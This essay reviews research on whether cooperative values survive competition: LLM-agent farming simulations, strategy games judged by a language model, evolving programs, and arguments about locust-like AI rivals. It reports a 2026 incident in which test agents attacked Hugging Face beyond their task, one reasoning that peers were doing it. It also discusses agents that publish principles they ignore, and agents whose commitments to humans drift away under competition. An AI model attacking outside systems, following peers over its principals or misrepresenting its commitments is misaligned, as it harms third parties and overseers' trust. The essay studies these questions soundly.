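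Chassang proves that no finite number of such rules makes sharing evolutionarily stable. No farm checks whether its partners follow the highest rule, so a farm that drops it keeps all its partners and may gain some. While every farm obeys every rule, though, dropping the highest one brings no advantage, so the change spreads only by chance, as unconditional cooperation does among tit-for-tat players. The collapse may therefore be slow, but competition does not restore the lost rule.

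A population of selfish farms, on the other hand, is stable. A newcomer that shares half of its beer invests half as much as its neighbours, and one that refuses to trade with selfish farms has no partners.

Chassang's solution is a rule that also protects itself. Farms that follow it share with humans and trade only with farms that have all the same principles, including this one. A farm that drops any part of the rule loses all its partners. If selfish farms make up a share u of the population and enforcers give away a share s of their beer, then on average

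- each enforcer invests (1 − s)(1 − u)
- each selfish farm invests u.

Enforcers that give away half do better than selfish farms as long as fewer than a third of the farms are selfish. Above a third, they do worse than selfish farms, and their strictness eventually leaves them worse off than if they traded with everyone. When two thirds of the farms are selfish, an enforcer invests only a quarter as much as a selfish farm, while a farm that shared half and traded with everyone would invest half as much as a selfish farm.

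Selfish farms therefore need a third of the population to displace enforcers, but enforcers need two thirds to displace selfish farms. In a population of ten that replaces one farm at a time, Chassang's formulas give a single selfish newcomer about a 1 in 38 chance of taking over from enforcers, and a single enforcer a 1 in 19,683 chance of taking over from selfish farms. If both kinds of newcomer are rare, and equally so, the population spends 512 times as long in the selfish state as in the enforcing one.

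Chassang concludes that this kind of enforcement does not last in the long run, but it may take a very long time to break down. In a population of 100, a single selfish newcomer has less than a 1 in 200 quadrillion chance of taking over. The main danger to a large population of enforcers is that many farms change their principles at about the same time.

### Enforcing only from a strong majority

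Chassang then considers "pragmatic" enforcers, which change their behaviour according to their share of the population. In one version, they behave just like selfish farms while they are in the minority. Once they make up half of the population, they trade only with each other. They begin sharing beer with humans at 85% and share half of it, their full rate, at 95%.

| Enforcers in the population | Share of beer they give to humans | Each enforcer invests | Each selfish farm invests |
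|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 0% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 25% | 0.675 | 0.1 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.475 | 0.05 |

Pragmatic enforcers never invest less than selfish farms, so competition never puts them at a disadvantage. Chassang proves that if newcomers are rare and equally likely to be of either kind, every farm in the population is a pragmatic enforcer at least half of the time. With the thresholds in the table, this would be true of a population of ten about 99% of the time.

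However, humans get nothing until the enforcers make up more than 85% of the population. Until they reach half, the enforcers behave just like selfish farms, and only their written principles show that they intend to share later.

### What the language models did

Chassang also ran the game with 100 LLM agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Each had a list of up to ten written principles, which was also its only memory. The agents had to learn which seeds grew best, so they had to fit notes about farming into the same list as their commitments to humans. Each round, 40 farms changed hands. For each farm, there was also a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one principle using only the latest results. The model then revised every farm's whole list.

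The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 rounds for each set of starting principles.

| Starting principles | Share of beer given to humans | Beer given to humans | Beer produced | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share half | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Also refuse partners that don't share | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners that are less selective | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
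| Relax the restrictions when sharing is low | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

The ranking fits the theory, and ten runs with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, produced the same order. But sharing declined under all four sets of principles, and under the first three it had fallen to about 6% by the last 20 rounds. The self-protecting rule kept the rate of sharing up for longer than the simpler ban on selfish partners, but humans got hardly any more beer because the farms turned down so many trades.

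Competition may not have caused all of the decline. Agents often weakened their commitments gradually or replaced them with notes about seeds, and they could have done so even if generous farms had expanded as fast as selfish ones. Chassang reports no runs in which farms changed hands at random, which would have separated the effect of competition from that of this gradual drift.

The pragmatic agents also differed from those in the theory. They never stopped sharing entirely, because their principles required them to give 30% even when their partner had made no commitment to humans. Unlike the other agents, they also knew the average rate of sharing in the previous round. They completed almost the same proportion of trades as the stricter enforcers, so flexible enforcement may not be the main reason humans got more beer.

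### What if agents can hide their principles?

These results depend on farms seeing their partners' principles before they trade, and the simulation gave each agent an accurate account of its partner's commitments. A real agent could publish generous principles and ignore them. Chassang notes that Anthropic publishes a detailed constitution for Claude, but that outsiders may find it hard to check whether the model applies it to every important decision. Agents could instead judge partners by their past behaviour, but pragmatic enforcers in the minority would then look selfish and could not recognise each other.

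Enforcement by refusing to trade also works only if agents need each other. A farm that grew both barley and hops could ignore the enforcers. Chassang accepts that the approach would fail if production became concentrated in a few large organisations.

Chassang sees early signs of such evolution in a 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents traded methods on an improvised message board. One noted that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. The incident reports contain no sign that any agent fully copied itself. Instead, ideas spread from agent to agent, which the farming game doesn't model.

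### Should cooperators punish generosity?

An enforcer that refuses a trade goes without the beer it would have received. In other games, punishing a selfish player means keeping what one would otherwise have given away, so the punisher gains immediately. In those games, the second-order free rider, who cooperates but does not punish, is someone who keeps giving to exploiters.

Glass (2026) studies this version of the problem in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with a recipient or takes everything. The recipient has no say, but the players also meet with their roles reversed. Each player's strategy is a short document in plain English. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and works out whether the dictator's strategy requires sharing with that recipient.

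Glass assumes that each additional unit is worth less the more a player already has. Taking all 60 units is worth 4.11 to the dictator, while an even split is worth 3.43 to each player. Sharing equally lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43, about five times as much.

Each of nine strategies played against every other strategy and against itself. The winner, Mirror, shares with exactly those players that would share with it. The strategy that always shares came eighth, and the one that always takes came last.

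If everyone else cooperates, though, unconditional sharers can become more common by chance, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This leaves the group open to exploiters. Two of the strategies address this problem in opposite ways.

Cooperation Coalition deters unconditional sharing by taking from exploiters and anyone who shares with them, so a player that shares with everyone loses income. Chivalry protects unconditional sharers by treating each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. A player gains 0.68 by taking from an unconditional sharer but loses 3.43 for each follower of Chivalry that responds, so exploitation yields a net gain only if unconditional sharers outnumber followers of Chivalry by more than five to one.

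Followers of Cooperation Coalition and followers of Chivalry share with ordinary cooperators and punish exploiters, but they also punish each other. Chivalry's followers object that Cooperation Coalition takes from innocent players, and Cooperation Coalition's followers object that Chivalry supports players who subsidise exploiters. Conflict is therefore possible even in a group with no selfish members.

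Glass then modelled a population in which successful strategies become more common. With strong selection, about 80% of 2,000 random starting mixtures ended with the population split about equally among Mirror, Cooperation Coalition and another conditional strategy, with almost no unconditional sharers. In the other 20%, Chivalry survived and unconditional sharers made up about a sixth of the population. Average welfare differed by only 0.3% between the two outcomes.

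Cooperation in this game depends on diminishing returns. If 60 units were worth exactly twice as much as 30, sharing would create no extra value, and the strategy that always takes would do as well as the best conditional ones. The results also depend on which nine strategies took part, since a new one could change which of the others survive.

The result depends even more on a neutral judge that every player has to obey. The language model fills this role by applying every strategy as written, so no player can promise to share and then take. When two Mirror players meet, their strategies allow them either to both share or to both take, and the model chose sharing. Two other models matched more than 96% of its decisions, so the result doesn't depend on one model's judgement.

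### Judging others by one's own rule

A much larger search supports deterrence over protection. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) examines 1,048,576 moral systems, each combining a rule for when to help with a rule for deciding who has a good reputation. In 114,688 of them, nearly everyone cooperates and has a good reputation when mistakes are rare. Only 4,608 of these resist both unconditional defectors and unconditional cooperators in every type of two-player dilemma it considers.

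To keep out unconditional cooperators, a community has to treat helping someone with a bad reputation as a fault, as Cooperation Coalition does when players share with exploiters.

Peña and colleagues also found that in the most stable cooperative systems, the community judges people by the same rule its members follow. If members refuse to help people in bad standing, but the community marks down anyone who refuses help, loyal members lose their reputations for following the rule. Others can then no longer tell them from cheats. Only 256 systems resist every alternative in every dilemma. In these systems, the community judges consistently, and members in bad standing always cooperate to make amends.

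The analysis assumes that one observer judges each interaction and that everybody accepts the verdict. If people held different views of the same person, someone who refused to help a cheat might look like a cheat to others.

### Programs that stopped stealing

*Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment without judges, reputations or rules of conduct. It began with 16,384 computer programs, each made of 32 random bytes. In each round, every program received 24 units of energy and met another program. Each instruction used one unit, and the program with more energy ran faster. A program could reproduce only by overwriting its partner's code with its own. One instruction, STEAL, took energy from the partner but lost a fifth of it in the transfer.

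Programs that copied themselves emerged from the random bytes, as they had in earlier work of this kind. The programs made little use of STEAL, which took energy from a partner, whether the amount was fixed or under their control. Standard theory would predict that thieves take over in these conditions, because stealing gave a program more energy and most of its partners were randomly chosen strangers that it couldn't remember.

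Jha and colleagues trace this to the link between energy and reproduction. Theft drains the pair's total energy, so both programs slow down and may fail to finish copying themselves. Programs that don't steal build up reserves from round to round and run faster as a result. In one encounter, such a program stopped a thief mid-run and overwrote it.

The waste involved in stealing can't be the whole explanation. In a version that made stealing easier to evolve, the researchers varied how much of the stolen energy reached the thief. Thieves made up 21% of the population when they received 25% of the energy they stole and 20% when they received 95%, so stealing remained fairly common in that version.

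In a simpler model, the outcome depends on the timing of reproduction. Defectors take over if the players' energy after an interaction determines which of them gets to copy itself, because they have just profited from cheating, but cooperators take over if energy before the interaction determines it. When the timing could evolve too, cooperators won if mutual defection reduced the pair's total energy or left it unchanged. Cooperators still kept a substantial share of the population if mutual defection increased the total.

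In one version where the decision comes before the interaction, the winner copies itself onto its partner. Each player then interacts with its own copy, so cooperators always meet cooperators. This is assortment, even though partners may arrive at random.

Even the programs that never stole reproduced by erasing their partners. Cooperation was also fragile. When the experimenters gave some programs much more energy than others, populations with random partners collapsed into simpler programs with little energy, while programs that met only their immediate neighbours kept their energy and complexity.

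### Do ruthless agents have a built-in advantage?

Several writers doubt that cooperators can win such contests in the long run. In *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, the entrepreneur Kristian Rönn argues that defectors will eventually replace all the cooperators unless something enforces or rewards cooperation. He calls selection pressures that reward harmful behaviour "Darwinian demons". His examples include social media companies that copy each other's most addictive features and small countries that cut taxes to compete for capital. He thinks blaming individuals misses the cause, because a company or country that refuses to take part loses ground to those that do.

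In *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Rönn answers the objection that cooperation is everywhere in nature. He argues that each major step in evolution succeeded because something suppressed the selfish parts, and that we see only the successes. He imagines ten billion sealed rooms, each containing an ecosystem with a one in six chance of destroying itself each generation. After 126 generations, about one room still has life in it. Its inhabitants would think life very secure, but only because no one survived in the other rooms to see it fail.

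This argument weakens the evidence that cooperation is robust without showing that it is fragile. Rönn says he doesn't know whether life tends to destroy itself. In a comment below the essay, he gives what he considers one of the best arguments against the idea: if life is diverse enough, a disaster is unlikely to kill every form of it, and the survivors' numbers should then stabilise.

In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two worries that writers often treat as one. The first is about contests that leave everyone worse off, such as arms races. All sides would prefer to stop, so better ways of making binding agreements could help.

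His second worry is that good values may themselves be a handicap. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values can match their rivals by copying them. For example, an agent that wants to help people could compete for resources in exactly the same way as one that wants to make paperclips, and differ only in how it uses them at the end.

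Carlsmith thinks this assumption may fail. His main example is a "locust-like" agent, which wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. It might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Rivals that wanted to use the galaxy would not burn it, and they couldn't negotiate a slower pace, because the locust has no other goal to trade for. Good agents might also be at a disadvantage if they refuse to lie, have to protect vulnerable humans, or stop to consider whether they are making a mistake.

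In the farming game, the assumption fails for farms that share from the start, because they can't match selfish ones. Pragmatic enforcers partly solve this by copying the selfish strategy until they are safely in the majority, so they don't fall behind. But this works only because selfish farms need trading partners, so it may not work against Carlsmith's locusts, which may need nothing from anyone else.

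Carlsmith discusses preventing or constraining competition with rivals of that kind. People could ban the creation of agents with locust-like values, or limit reproduction, military build-up and expansion into space. He finds this frightening because it would take great foresight and control, and might lead to tyranny or a world that has stopped learning. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of such restriction, at least against locust-like values.

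Members of the audience and online readers raised several objections:

- Defending a galaxy may be much easier than attacking one. One reader put the chance of this at about 80% and estimated that ignoring locusts entirely would therefore lose only about 20% of the future's expected value.
- Competition in markets often rewards those who give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets serve whoever has money, and those buyers might not care about anything good.
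- He had chosen the rival to suit his argument. Carlsmith conceded that this was "a little cheat-sy" and saw some hope in it, because real competition may never produce that particular rival.

Carlsmith also doubts that a world of locusts would be worthless. The locusts would need intelligence to build spaceships and fight rivals, and consciousness might come with it.

The last objection seems to me the strongest logically, because we can conceive of a rival with an advantage without knowing much about how likely it is to appear. However, a rival needn't be a perfect locust to cause trouble, since in the farming game it only has to keep the half that others give away.

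### An institution without a centre

A soybean plant protects its own interests when it cuts off an idle nodule, whereas Chassang's enforcers apply one rule to every partner, including partners that have never harmed them, and lose beer whenever they refuse a trade. These farms therefore have an institution, even though none of them is in charge. Ostrom's villages also policed themselves, but they appointed particular people to do it.

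Rönn proposes a similar arrangement for companies. Forecasters would predict how much good or harm each company will do, and those predictions would set its reputation score. A company would lose points for doing business with a low-scoring one. If an AI developer behaved recklessly, the chip maker TSMC would therefore have a reason to stop supplying it. If TSMC kept supplying it, ASML, which makes the machines TSMC depends on, would have a reason to pressure TSMC.

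This chain also needs somebody at the top who cares about the scores. Rönn suggests pension funds, which manage $51 trillion in OECD countries and have duties to the public. His decentralised system therefore still relies on a central group with the power to make everyone else take part.

Chassang's self-protecting rule needs no central authority, but it works only once a majority of agents enforce it. In the farming game, most agents enforce it from the start because humans write every agent's initial principles. If the agents came from many competing developers, someone would have to persuade or compel most of those developers to adopt the same rule. The agents could then enforce it day to day without an outside authority, but they might still need one to get it adopted.

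The self-replicating programs come closest to doing without an institution, since they had no shared rule and nothing to apply one. But the experimenters made every instruction use energy and made stealing waste some of it, and no program could evolve a way around these limits.
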